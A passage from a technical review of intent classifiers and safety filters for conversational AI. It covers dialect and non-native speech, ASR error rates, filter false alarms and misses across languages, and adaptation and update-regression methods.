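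Part of the reason may be that English fine-tuning had damaged the lowest layers. Resetting only the first two layers to their pretrained state raised accuracy on the development data by 0.9 points. However, layer swapping needs labelled dialect requests and still did slightly worse than adding spelling mistakes to translated data.

Norwegian was an easy test, since every basic classifier scored above 92%. The researchers suspect that its dialects differ less from the standard language, and from each other, than those in other versions of xSID. A Bavarian team could try the spelling mistakes first because they take almost no effort, but it shouldn't expect to reach 97%.

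### How learners phrase requests to an assistant

Dialect speakers have a full vocabulary, but the classifier may not cover it. Learners often can't think of the right word, even when the classifier covers it.

In *Mental Workload and Language Production in Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction*, Wu, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked 16 native English speakers and 16 native Mandarin speakers, who rated their English as moderate, to use Google Assistant. Each person completed 12 tasks, such as setting an alarm or changing the volume. The instructions were pictures, so participants had to find their own words instead of reading them from a prompt.

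The Mandarin speakers found this harder. Their average workload score was 42.0 out of 120, compared with 27.0 for the native speakers. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in commands per task, words per command, or variety of words. The Mandarin speakers averaged 7.4 words per command and the native speakers 8.3.

This comparison of 16 people per group doesn't show that learners phrase requests like native speakers. The 95% interval for the difference in command length runs from 1.8 fewer words to 0.5 more. The analysis also left out failed tasks, where unusual phrasing would cause the most problems. And two commands can have the same length and variety but share no words.

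The interviews from the same experiment, in *See what I'm saying?* (Wu, Rough and colleagues, 2020), describe a learner who didn't know the word "volume" and said "voice" or "sound" instead. "Sound" would probably work, but "change the voice" can also mean switching to a different voice if the assistant offers several. Perfect speech recognition and a more accurate classifier wouldn't fix this. The assistant would have to ask what the user meant or use context, such as music playing loudly.

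Learners also had trouble with the names of people and places. When one spelled out an unknown word, the assistant didn't recognize the letters. Several paused to plan a sentence, and the assistant treated the pause as the end of the request. When this happens, the classifier receives an incomplete request. Native speakers complained that the assistant waited too long before answering. The length of pause that ends a turn can be changed without retraining, but one value won't suit both groups.

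### Speech recognition by first language and proficiency

Cumbal, Moell and colleagues (2024), in *You don't understand me!*, compared three older recognisers on native speakers and learners of Swedish. These are the word error rates, in percent:

| Recogniser | Reading, native | Reading, learners | Conversation, native | Conversation, learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16.2 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
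| Microsoft | 11.1 | 41.0 | 35.6 | 50.7 |
| Wav2vec2 | 52.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 66.3 |

With Google's recogniser, learners had twice the error rate of native speakers when reading aloud but almost the same rate in conversation. Learners' error rates rose in conversation, but the native speakers' rate more than doubled. A test on read sentences can therefore be misleading about the gap in real use. Each part had only six native speakers, so a couple of unclear speakers could change the result.

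The recognisers often got some words wrong for learners but not for native speakers, including *förstår* ("understand") and *repetera* ("repeat"). Learners use these two words to say they are lost, so the errors affect requests for help and matter more than their number suggests. Very short answers from both groups sometimes produced no transcript.

A speaker's first language also makes a large difference to error rates. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) tested several recognisers and measured an average error rate of 0.7% for US speakers and 14.3% for native speakers of Vietnamese. Hindi speakers had the lowest error rate of the non-native groups, about 11 points below that of the Vietnamese speakers. A company that tests its phone line with non-native speakers could therefore get very different results depending on their first languages.

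Sun, Zhu and Shi (2025) measured error by proficiency level in *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR*. They used recordings of English learners graded on the CEFR, a European scale from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native speakers. Whisper small had a word error rate of nearly 17% at level A2 and under 8% at C1. More than half of the errors were extra or missing words, which often come from hesitations and fillers.

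Fine-tuning Whisper on the learners' speech lowered the overall error rate from 10.2% to 9.2%. However, the error rate for A2 speakers, which was already the highest, rose by about a fifth. These speakers contributed only 2.7% of the words in the data, so the increase barely affected the overall rate.

Intent accuracy may have fallen less than transcription accuracy. On the development data, the fine-tuned model inserted 295 words into its transcripts of A2 speech, and 224 of them were "and". A few extra "ands" raise the word error rate substantially but rarely change what somebody is asking for.

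Sun and colleagues reduced the overall rate further, to 7.2%, by training Whisper to predict the speaker's level as well as the words, and by adding copies of A2 recordings with short stretches of time or pitch blanked out. Compared with plain fine-tuning, these changes lowered the A2 rate by about six points, to roughly 14%.

*Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), which studies online Spanish lessons, warns that ASR may also replace a learner's mistake with the form it predicts. This is a problem for a language teacher who needs to hear the mistake, but it often helps an intent classifier, just as Whisper's tendency to write standard German helped with dialect. The risk is that the recogniser outputs the wrong word and the transcript shows no sign that anything was unclear.

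### Accent, grammar, vocabulary and education

"Non-native" combines several differences that affect different parts of the system:

| Difference | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | Standard words with unfamiliar sounds | Causes ASR errors but has no effect on typed messages |
| Grammar | "Why my card not working?" | Often small, because the keywords survive |
| Vocabulary | "Voice" instead of "volume" | Can change the apparent intent even with a perfect transcript |
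| Education | Not knowing the term "direct debit" | Affects native speakers as well |

Studies rarely separate the effects of language background and education. The Chinese students in Abro and colleagues' experiment were non-native speakers but also postgraduates, and Wu and colleagues recruited at a university. Neither study can show how well a classifier would perform for customers who left school early, whatever their first language. CEFR levels don't isolate a single cause either, because a speaker's grammar, vocabulary and fluency tend to improve together.

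Accent is the easiest to study separately, though even here the evidence needs care. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026), in *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, tested LLMs that accept audio on two sets of spoken banking requests. MInDS-14 English was part of the fine-tuning data, while Skit-S2I, which has Indian-accented speech, was not. Each has 14 intents. The macro-F1 scores were:

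| Model | MInDS-14 English | Skit-S2I, Indian accents |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, before fine-tuning | 0.859 | 0.831 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, after | 0.970 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2-Audio, before fine-tuning | 0.794 | 0.795 |
| Qwen2-Audio, after | 0.974 | 0.851 |

After fine-tuning, the models scored 6 to 12 points lower on the Indian-accented requests than on the others. Most of this gap probably comes from training on one dataset and not the other, rather than from the accent, because before fine-tuning the gap was less than three points for one model and zero for the other. Scores on the Indian-accented requests also rose by 6 to 8 points after fine-tuning, although the intent training used none of them.

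This is encouraging for a company that has trained a spoken-intent model once. But it doesn't show how much an accent reduces performance, because the two datasets also differ in their requests and recording conditions. The result may also not apply to other accents, since recognisers did much better with Hindi speakers than with Vietnamese speakers.

A cleaner experiment would follow the example of the Bavarian recordings and vary one thing at a time. A native speaker could read out learners' requests, which would keep the learners' grammar and vocabulary but remove their accent. Learners could then read out native speakers' requests, which would do the reverse. If accuracy dropped only when learners did the reading, the company should work on its ASR rather than retrain the classifier.

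The studies of learners described here measure ASR errors, workload or wording, but none reports intent accuracy by CEFR level. Sun and colleagues' figures show that ASR makes about twice as many errors at A2 as at C1, but the Bavarian transcripts are a good reason not to assume that a classifier also gets twice as many intents wrong.

### Separating intent from phrasing in an LLM's answers

A low accuracy score doesn't reveal whether a model fails because of how people phrase things or because it is unreliable with everybody. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose a way to tell these apart. They send an LLM several requests with different intents, phrase each one in several ways, and run each phrasing many times. They then split the variation in the answers into three parts:

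- intent: how much the average answer changes when the request itself changes
- phrasing: how much it changes when only the wording changes
- model uncertainty: how much answers still vary when the exact same prompt is repeated

For numerical answers, these are shares of the variance and add up to 1. An intent label isn't a number, so for labels Kunievsky and Evans use entropy, H, which measures in bits how unpredictable the label is:

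H(label) = I(label; intent) + I(label; phrasing | intent) + H(label | intent, phrasing)

The first term on the right is how much the intent reveals about the label. The second is how much more the phrasing reveals once the intent is known. The third is the unpredictability that remains.

Suppose a bank tests an LLM on equal numbers of *freeze card* and *lost card* requests, half in native phrasing and half in learner phrasing. The LLM gets everything right except the learners' requests to freeze a card, which it always labels *lost card*, so its accuracy is 75%. A quarter of the labels are *freeze card* and three quarters are *lost card*, so the entropy of the labels, H(label), is 0.81 bits. Of these, 0.31 come from intent, 0.50 (62%) from phrasing and none from uncertainty.

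Now suppose the LLM labels every *freeze card* request as if by coin toss, whoever wrote it. Accuracy is still 75% and H(label) is still 0.81 bits, but the 0.50 bits now count as uncertainty and the phrasing share is zero. The bank's problem in the first case was with learners, but here the classifier can't recognise *freeze card*, so examples of learners' English wouldn't be the obvious remedy.

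The method measures consistency, so it can't replace accuracy. An LLM that always swapped the two labels would have an intent share of 100% and get every request wrong.

Kunievsky and Evans applied the numerical version to five LLaMA and Gemma models, collecting nearly 1.8 million answers to estimation questions about topics such as travel and personal finance. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers from the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% in the three larger ones. Phrasing also affected the larger models' answers more. The small models' answers were so erratic that neither the question nor its wording explained much of the variation.

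These percentages are weak evidence about intent classification, because a new "intent" in this experiment was usually the same question with a different value, such as another income in a question about tax. A bank's classifier would normally give both versions the same label.

Kunievsky and Evans also say that sensitivity to phrasing is often correlated with dialect, accent or education, and could therefore disadvantage some groups. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. They varied the phrasing by translating each question through a chain of other languages and back into English, which gives varied but mostly fluent sentences. To test whether an LLM treats dialect speakers or learners differently, a team would have to use requests those people wrote.

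## Filters for harmful requests across languages and dialects

Many conversational systems use a second classifier to detect harmful requests, and they refuse the requests it flags. Developers build these safety filters in the same ways as intent classifiers, so the filters can fail for the same reasons when a company takes them to new users. However, when a filter wrongly flags a request, an ordinary user is refused, while a harmful request that it misses may hurt somebody else.

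### Why a small rise in false alarms matters

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that the filter flags 1% of harmless requests. The system then wrongly refuses about 10 of every 1,000 requests. If the filter flags 3% of harmless requests from people who write in a particular dialect, the system wrongly refuses about 30 of every 1,000 requests from them.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of harmful requests, about one flagged request in 12 is harmful when the false-alarm rate is 1%, and about one in 34 when it is 3%. The company may not notice a 3% rate among dialect speakers, because if they send 5% of all requests, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

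Misses are rarer because harmful requests are rare. If the miss rate for the same group rose from 10% to 30%, the filter would miss one more harmful request in every 5,000. That one request could still do more damage than 100 wrongful refusals. Let M be the cost of a miss, R the cost of a wrongful refusal and p the probability that a request is harmful. Refusing is the cheaper choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + M)

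If allowing a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should refuse any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. A sensible filter may therefore refuse many requests that are probably harmless. But this rule works only if the estimated probability of harm is accurate for every group. It also adds together harms to different people, so it can't show whether those harms are distributed fairly.

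### Bias in the labels

The best-known early evidence concerns African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of this dialect correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

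Part of the problem was in the annotation. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was in African American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

A better encoder doesn't correct such labels. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 10% of harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, but only 5% of other harmless tweets. A classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would have twice the false-alarm rate on tweets in the dialect as on other tweets. If the same annotators labelled the test set, the classifier's measured error would be zero.

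Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to remove the bias by training their classifier not to use signs of the dialect as evidence of toxicity. This substantially reduced false alarms and barely affected detection.

Later studies found the problem in other parts of AI systems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score an LLM's answers during its training. These models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on text in African American Language, another name for the dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on 4,616 prompts and versions of them in five English dialects. One filter flagged more harmless prompts when they were in dialect, while another missed more harmful ones, so a company can't assume which kind of error a dialect will increase. But the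 dialect versions were generated from a few examples, and real speakers may write differently.

### False alarms and misses by language

PolyGuard is a filter for 17 languages, trained on 1.91 million examples, most of them machine-translated from English. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) report an F1 of 87.1 for harmful requests on their own multilingual test, compared with 68.0 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. The gap between English and other languages depends heavily on the test. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 87.9 in English to 83.0 in other languages on one dataset, and from 72.1 to 35.3 on another.

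F1 combines misses and false alarms, so it can't show which group of people is affected. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the two errors separately for a pair of filters with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. These are the rates in percent:

| Language group | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
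| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

The smaller filter flagged about two-thirds of harmless prompts in the "Indic" and "Southeast Asian" groups. The first group probably contains only Hindi and the second only Thai. PolyGuard's test set has no other Indic or Southeast Asian languages, and the published averages across languages match the group figures if each group contains only that one language. The results therefore give little information about Tamil or Indonesian.

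HaloGuard's developers say the false alarm rate in most other languages is four to five times the English rate, but their English figure of 4.3% comes from different tests. In the table, which has a row for English, only Hindi and Thai stand out for high false alarm rates.

They attribute these two results to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. That explanation doesn't fit their figures, because the share was even lower in the other three groups, where the filters did much better.

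An earlier version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm because its developers had translated only the harmful training examples. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Translating harmless examples as well reduced the problem. A company that adds a language to its filter therefore needs to train it on both ordinary and harmful messages in that language.

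Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used a harder test in 11 languages. Its harmless cases resemble hate speech because they mention a minority, for example, or quote an insult to object to it ("We fought hard for queer rights" is one). Its harmful cases are hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. These are some of the results, in percent:

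| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| German | 31.0 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 5.5 |
| Polish | 31.1 | 18.6 | 63.9 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

Both filters missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language, and the differences in misses between languages were larger than chance would produce. Both filters also had their lowest false-alarm rate in Hindi, so a report on false alarms alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. The differences in false alarms between languages could be due to chance.

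Changing Qwen3Guard's threshold wouldn't fix its poor detection of hate in Arabic and Hindi. The 8B model scored a random hateful message above a random harmless one 84% of the time in English, but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi (guessing would give 50%). Lowering the threshold in those two languages would catch more hate but flag nearly as many additional harmless messages. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised this figure from 65% to 81% on average in the other nine languages, but by only four points in Arabic and not at all in Hindi. PolyGuard had the same weakness in both languages even though its training data covered them, so listing a language as supported is poor evidence that a filter works in it.

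These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, since the test cases are deliberately difficult. The filters are also designed to judge requests to an LLM rather than hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues disclose that they all have ties to a company that develops harm-detection systems, although they didn't test its products.

*AfriGuard* (2026) tested filters on prompts in African languages and found that some tended to miss harmful prompts while others tended to flag harmless ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) examined how LLMs respond to harmful requests and found that their safeguards were usually only slightly weaker outside English. An LLM may therefore refuse some harmful requests that a weak filter misses.

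### A filter trained for Singapore

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, mixes in words from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that "jump down MRT track", which refers to the city's trains, is a common way to express frustration, but that most general-purpose filters flag it as self-harm. Such a false alarm does less harm if the assistant answers the question and mentions a helpline instead of refusing.

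*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government uses, which combines a frozen encoder from OpenAI with a small trained network. The 26,207 training texts are mostly comments from local forums, and training takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. The average F1 was 80.3 with local comments alone, 45.3 with public English datasets alone, and 81.5 with both. The encoder was the same each time, so it could already represent Singlish well enough, and the filter trained only on English datasets lacked suitable labelled examples.

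The next table compares the F1 scores, in percent, of LionGuard 2 and general filters. The Singlish and Tamil columns come from RabakBench, a test that Chua and colleagues built from 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations.

| Filter | Singapore comments | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 77.0 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 57.1 | 69.6 | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54.7 | 64.0 | 7.4 |
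| Google Model Armor | 36.8 | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | 79.0 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | – | 81.7 | 76.7 |

LionGuard 2's lead in Singlish is probably smaller than it looks. The same team built the filter and RabakBench, and used the same three LLMs to label the filter's training data and the benchmark. The filter could therefore learn the labeling patterns of the LLMs whose labels it was tested against. The team also added texts to RabakBench because existing filters, including those from AWS and OpenAI, had misclassified them.

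RabakBench's F1 scores are also a poor measure of false alarms, because 76.6% of its texts are unsafe. A program that flagged everything would have 76.6% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 86.7%. That is higher than the average of any of the 13 general filters that Chua and colleagues tested, and only slightly below LionGuard 2's score in Singlish. In a deployment where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same program would wrongly refuse the other 999.

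The comparison of training data is better evidence that local labels were worth collecting, because only the data differs. A gap of 35 points is hard to explain by labelling habits alone. But local data in one language variety didn't solve the problem in all the others. LionGuard 2's training data had almost no Tamil, and adding machine-translated Tamil comments made the results worse. For Tamil, one of the newer general filters would currently work better.

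### When the definition of harm changes

"How many cannabis plants can I grow at home?" is an ordinary legal question in most of Canada, but growing any is a crime in Singapore. If the operator wants the filter to follow local law, the sentence may need a different label in each country, like the *factura* request in Spain and Mexico. Someone has to decide which rule applies and give the filter the user's location or the rule itself, because even a better encoder can't determine the label from the sentence alone.

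Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested this with rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. They treat French in Canada separately from other French, because a shared language doesn't imply shared rules. An LLM extracted the rules in the original languages, and the researchers then generated requests that broke or complied with them. These are the results on the harder requests, in percent:

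| Filter | Given the local rule | Violations caught | Permitted requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 4 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | No | 16 | 1 |
| PolyGuard | No | 21 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 72 | 0 |
| BabelGuard 7B | Yes | 97 | 19 |

The first three filters hadn't been given the rules, so their low scores don't necessarily mean that they misunderstood the requests. Some rules concern how organisations develop and deploy AI, so a request can break one without being dangerous in the usual sense. BabelGuard had trained on examples from the same benchmark. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is more informative. Its average F1 on six ordinary multilingual benchmarks was lower than PolyGuard's (0.71 compared with 0.77), so its large lead here probably comes mostly from having the rule.

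People also disagree about harm within one country, so law is only part of the difficulty. When Kumar and colleagues had three people judge each item in a sample of English prompts and answers, agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, French annotators had labelled as hateful 55% of the cases that were officially harmless. If most French users share that view, a filter that flags those cases may suit France better than one that matches the official labels.

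Translated tests hide such differences, as they do for intents. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) uses prompts that native speakers wrote or checked in seven Southeast Asian languages, partly to include risks that translated English datasets miss. A company entering a new country needs similar local judgement to tell whether its filter is making mistakes.

Once the company has chosen a definition, it may be able to put that definition in a prompt instead of retraining the filter. It still has to check both how many violations the filter misses and how many allowed requests it flags. On BabelSafe's simpler requests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of violations but also flagged 27% of the requests that the rules allowed.

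## What adaptation takes and what it costs

A team whose classifier does badly in a new deployment can usually adapt it by adding a few examples, adjusting part of the network, or generating extra training messages automatically, instead of collecting a large dataset and starting again. Several of these methods work with five to 20 labeled examples per intent, but they differ in what the company has to store for each deployment and how much each later request costs.

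### Adding examples without changing any weights

Adapting a nearest-example classifier means labelling some messages from the new deployment and storing their vectors. Ten examples for each of Banking77's 77 intents make 770 vectors, which take up about 3 megabytes at 1,024 numbers per vector. All of a company's deployments can share one encoder. A classification head on a frozen encoder takes up less space than the stored vectors, at about 79,000 numbers for 77 intents, but it needs about a minute of training.

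An LLM's prompt can hold examples too. This needs no training, but providers charge by the token, so the company pays for the same examples with every request. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) tested the effect of including examples, using four English datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. On short film-review phrases, examples raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 87.0 to 90.5 and doubled the price, from $192 to $387 per million requests. On news topics, they lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 91.4 to 90.6 and nearly tripled the price.

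Those tasks have two to 14 classes. Ten examples for each of 77 intents, at 15 tokens per example, would add 11,550 tokens to every prompt. At $3 per million input tokens, the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that study, this costs 3.5 cents per request, or $35 per thousand requests. Providers discount repeated text, and a system can fetch only the examples closest to the message, as Amazon's hybrid does. Even so, examples in a prompt make the most sense for short lists of intents or deployments with little traffic.

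### Few-shot fine-tuning

SetFit, a common method for learning from a few examples, trains the encoder on pairs of messages. It moves the vectors of two messages closer together if they have the same intent and further apart if they don't. Pairing produces many training examples from a small dataset. With eight messages for each of eight intents, the 64 messages form 2,016 pairs. A classification head then learns from the adjusted vectors.

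Basu also tested SetFit, the method used for the classifier that did so badly in Burmese, on standard English datasets with eight examples per intent. It reached 91.1% on eight MASSIVE intents, 85.9% on CLINC150 and 77.9% on Banking77. CLINC150 has nearly twice as many intents as Banking77, so the similarity of the intents seems to matter more than their number. On the eight MASSIVE intents, BERT reached 97.3% after training on all 4,283 labelled messages, about six points higher than SetFit with 64 examples.

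When each intent has only a few labeled examples, adding more can help a lot. Going from 8 to 16 examples per intent raised SetFit's Banking77 score to 82.6%, and going from 10 to 30 raised the score of BEA's six-intent classifier from 73.4% to 86.6%.

The encoder may not need fine-tuning at all. With ten examples per intent, Casanueva and colleagues' frozen encoders scored 85.2% on Banking77, higher than SetFit with 16, though the frozen encoders had been pretrained on conversation. *Signals and Queries* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using the same small encoder for both methods on dialogues, with 20 examples for each policy the system has to recognise. SetFit did no better than a simple head on the frozen encoder. The paper's explanation is that the range of situations the examples cover limits accuracy more than the choice of classifier or encoder does.

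SetFit also produces a separate network for each deployment. The one Basu used in English has 22 million parameters and takes up about 90 megabytes. One bank can easily store that, but a platform with thousands of customers would have to store thousands of these networks. A frozen encoder with a new head is the sensible thing to try first.

Yehudai and Bendel introduced FastFit in 2024 for tasks with many intents. It also learns by comparing examples. Rodrigues and Vas cite the FastFit paper's finding that putting examples in a prompt becomes impractical with many classes, while encoders that answer in about a millisecond remain attractive.

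### Small added weight modules

LoRA leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a matrix of pretrained weights, the adapted network uses:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A company can therefore keep one copy of a large model and store a small file of B and A matrices for each deployment.

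*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) compared SetFit, LoRA and examples in an LLM's prompt on datasets that include Banking77 and CLINC150. Their relative performance depended on the number of examples per intent. The comparison used LoRA to adapt a network with an ordinary classification head, so training had to set a row of weights from scratch for each of the 77 or 150 intents, using only a handful of messages per intent.

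Zaera and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune an LLM that reads a description of each candidate intent, so it had no separate row of weights to learn for each intent. They needed five messages per intent. In tests on messages to their own company's assistant, fine-tuning raised accuracy on supported requests from 76.8% to 85.6% when the LLM made every decision.

On the three Indian companies' chatbots, however, the same kind of tuning lowered accuracy on supported requests by 0.2 points for Curekart, 6.3 for Sofmattress and 5.2 for Powerplay11. The tuning also taught the LLM to reject out-of-scope requests, and the LLM probably rejected some supported ones too. Zaera and colleagues think this is more likely when the small classifier that proposes the candidate intents is weak. If the right intent isn't among the three candidates, the LLM can only choose a wrong one or reject the message.

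### Generated, restyled and live messages

If new users want the same things as the old ones but word their requests differently, a team can rewrite its training data and keep the labels. One way that takes very little effort is to add spelling mistakes, as Blaschke and colleagues did with Norwegian training sentences.

In *Conversation Style Transfer using Few-Shot Learning*, Roy, Shu and colleagues (2023) prompted an LLM to strip whole conversations of their style, then prompted it again, with a few example conversations, to add the style they wanted. They didn't need the same conversation written in both styles, because each set of examples links only one style to a plain version. F1 rose in three domains after they rewrote intent training data to match the style of the test data.

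Rewriting can also change what a message asks for while the label stays the same. When Roy and colleagues had two LLMs from 2022 rewrite human agents' replies as bot replies, human judges found that only 78% to 80% of the rewrites kept the original meaning. Current models probably do much better, but a team should still read a sample of the rewrites before training on them.

Live messages already have the right style, but they have no labels. A random sample is mostly messages the classifier already gets right, so teams often label ambiguous messages instead, where the top two intents have similar scores.

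*A new data augmentation method for intent classification enhancement* (2022), from IBM, describes a way to label ambiguous messages automatically. Suppose the classifier scores a message 0.41 for *lost card* and 0.39 for *freeze card*. The program finds similar messages and averages the classifier's scores for them. If one intent has a clearly higher average, the program adds the original message to the training data with that label. Otherwise, it leaves the message out.

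IBM tried this on a telephone system with 104 intents and about 3,300 hand-labelled examples. The program added 19,567 automatically labelled messages, and the error rate fell from 36.0% to 33.1%, even though only 67.8% of the automatic labels were right in a sample of 615. The improvement depended on averaging, because the error rate rose slightly, to 36.4%, when the researchers instead gave the same number of ambiguous messages the classifier's own top label.

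IBM's classifier was an older type that doesn't use a fine-tuned encoder, so the size of the gain may not carry over to classifiers that do. But Zaera and colleagues found that more training data improved their small BERT-type classifier even when the labels were noisy.

### Requests that fail after an update

Retraining can raise average accuracy and still break requests that used to work. Researchers call such a request a negative flip and measure how common they are with the negative flip rate:

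negative flip rate = requests right before the update and wrong after it ÷ all test requests

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips were common when researchers updated language models on standard tasks.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, measured the rate for intents. They trained RoBERTa on a small dataset, then retrained it after adding either more examples or new intents. They also tested a remedy that blends the old and new weights. These are the results, in percent:

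| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flips | Accuracy, blended | Negative flips, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, 500 more training examples | 81.8 | 83.4 | 3.3 | 83.4 | 1.4 |
| Banking77, 300 more training examples | 82.8 | 86.2 | 3.0 | 85.5 | 0.8 |
| MASSIVE, 13 new intents | 68.8 | 83.9 | 3.2 | 83.2 | 1.4 |
| Banking77, 7 new intents | 80.0 | 86.5 | 2.8 | 86.0 | 1.0 |

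In the first row, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. The updated classifier failed on 3.3% of requests that the old one had got right, so it must have fixed 4.9%, or about three requests for every two it broke. These new failures made up a fifth of its errors, a share that *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls the negative flip impact. Customers who have learned which phrasings work will notice the new failures before they notice the improvement.

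When an update adds intents, the negative flip rate understates the share of working requests that break, because the total includes requests for the new intents, which the old classifier couldn't get right. With 13 new MASSIVE intents, the rate was 3.2%, or 128 of the 4,000 test requests. The old classifier had been right on about 2,750 of the 4,000, so nearly one in 20 of the requests that used to work now failed.

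To blend the classifiers, Schumann and colleagues first continued training the old one on the old and new data together. They then took a weighted average of each weight before and after this training:

blended weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

A larger α preserves more of the old behaviour. The team can try different values without retraining, and the blended classifier is no slower than the original. On Banking77 with more examples, blending lowered accuracy by 0.7 points but reduced negative flips from 3.0% to 0.8%, a trade-off many companies would probably accept.

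A company that prompts an LLM faces the same risk when the provider releases a new version. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Average accuracy on instruction-following questions rose by 1.9 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but on 8.3% of those questions, the newer model's accuracy was reliably lower, by at least 20 percentage points.

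Xu and Wu found that accuracy on the same questions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by only 0.04 points when they ignored small differences in format. None of the questions concerned intents, but many intent systems look up the LLM's answer in a fixed list, and a stray word or punctuation mark can make that lookup fail.

Keeping the old model for risky requests is a difficult way to improve accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version of several open models. This rarely improved overall accuracy, because it also undid some of the new version's improvements. The paper defines the negative flip rate differently, as a share of the requests that the old model got right. By that definition, the 3.3% in the first row of the table would be 4.0%,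 so a team comparing published rates has to check how each one is defined.

### A cost model

The cost of running a classifier has a fixed part and a part that grows with traffic:

total cost = F + N × (p + e × c)

F is the fixed cost of labelling, training, testing and upkeep. N is the number of requests, p the price of processing one, e the share that the classifier gets wrong, and c the average cost of a wrong answer. If a trained classifier has the higher fixed cost, it becomes cheaper than a prompted LLM when:

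N > (F of classifier − F of LLM) ÷ [(p of LLM − p of classifier) + c × (e of LLM − e of classifier)]

If the part in square brackets is zero or negative, the classifier never catches up.

Suppose labelling and training cost $2,000. At 20 cents a label, that would pay for about 10,000 messages, the size of Banking77's training set. Engineers' time could easily cost more. With the LLM at $0.25 per thousand requests, as in Rodrigues and Vas's tests, and assuming equal accuracy and free local serving, the $2,000 pays for itself after 2,000 ÷ 0.00025 = 8 million requests. Other assumptions give very different answers:

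| Assumption | Requests before the $2,000 pays for itself |
|---|---|
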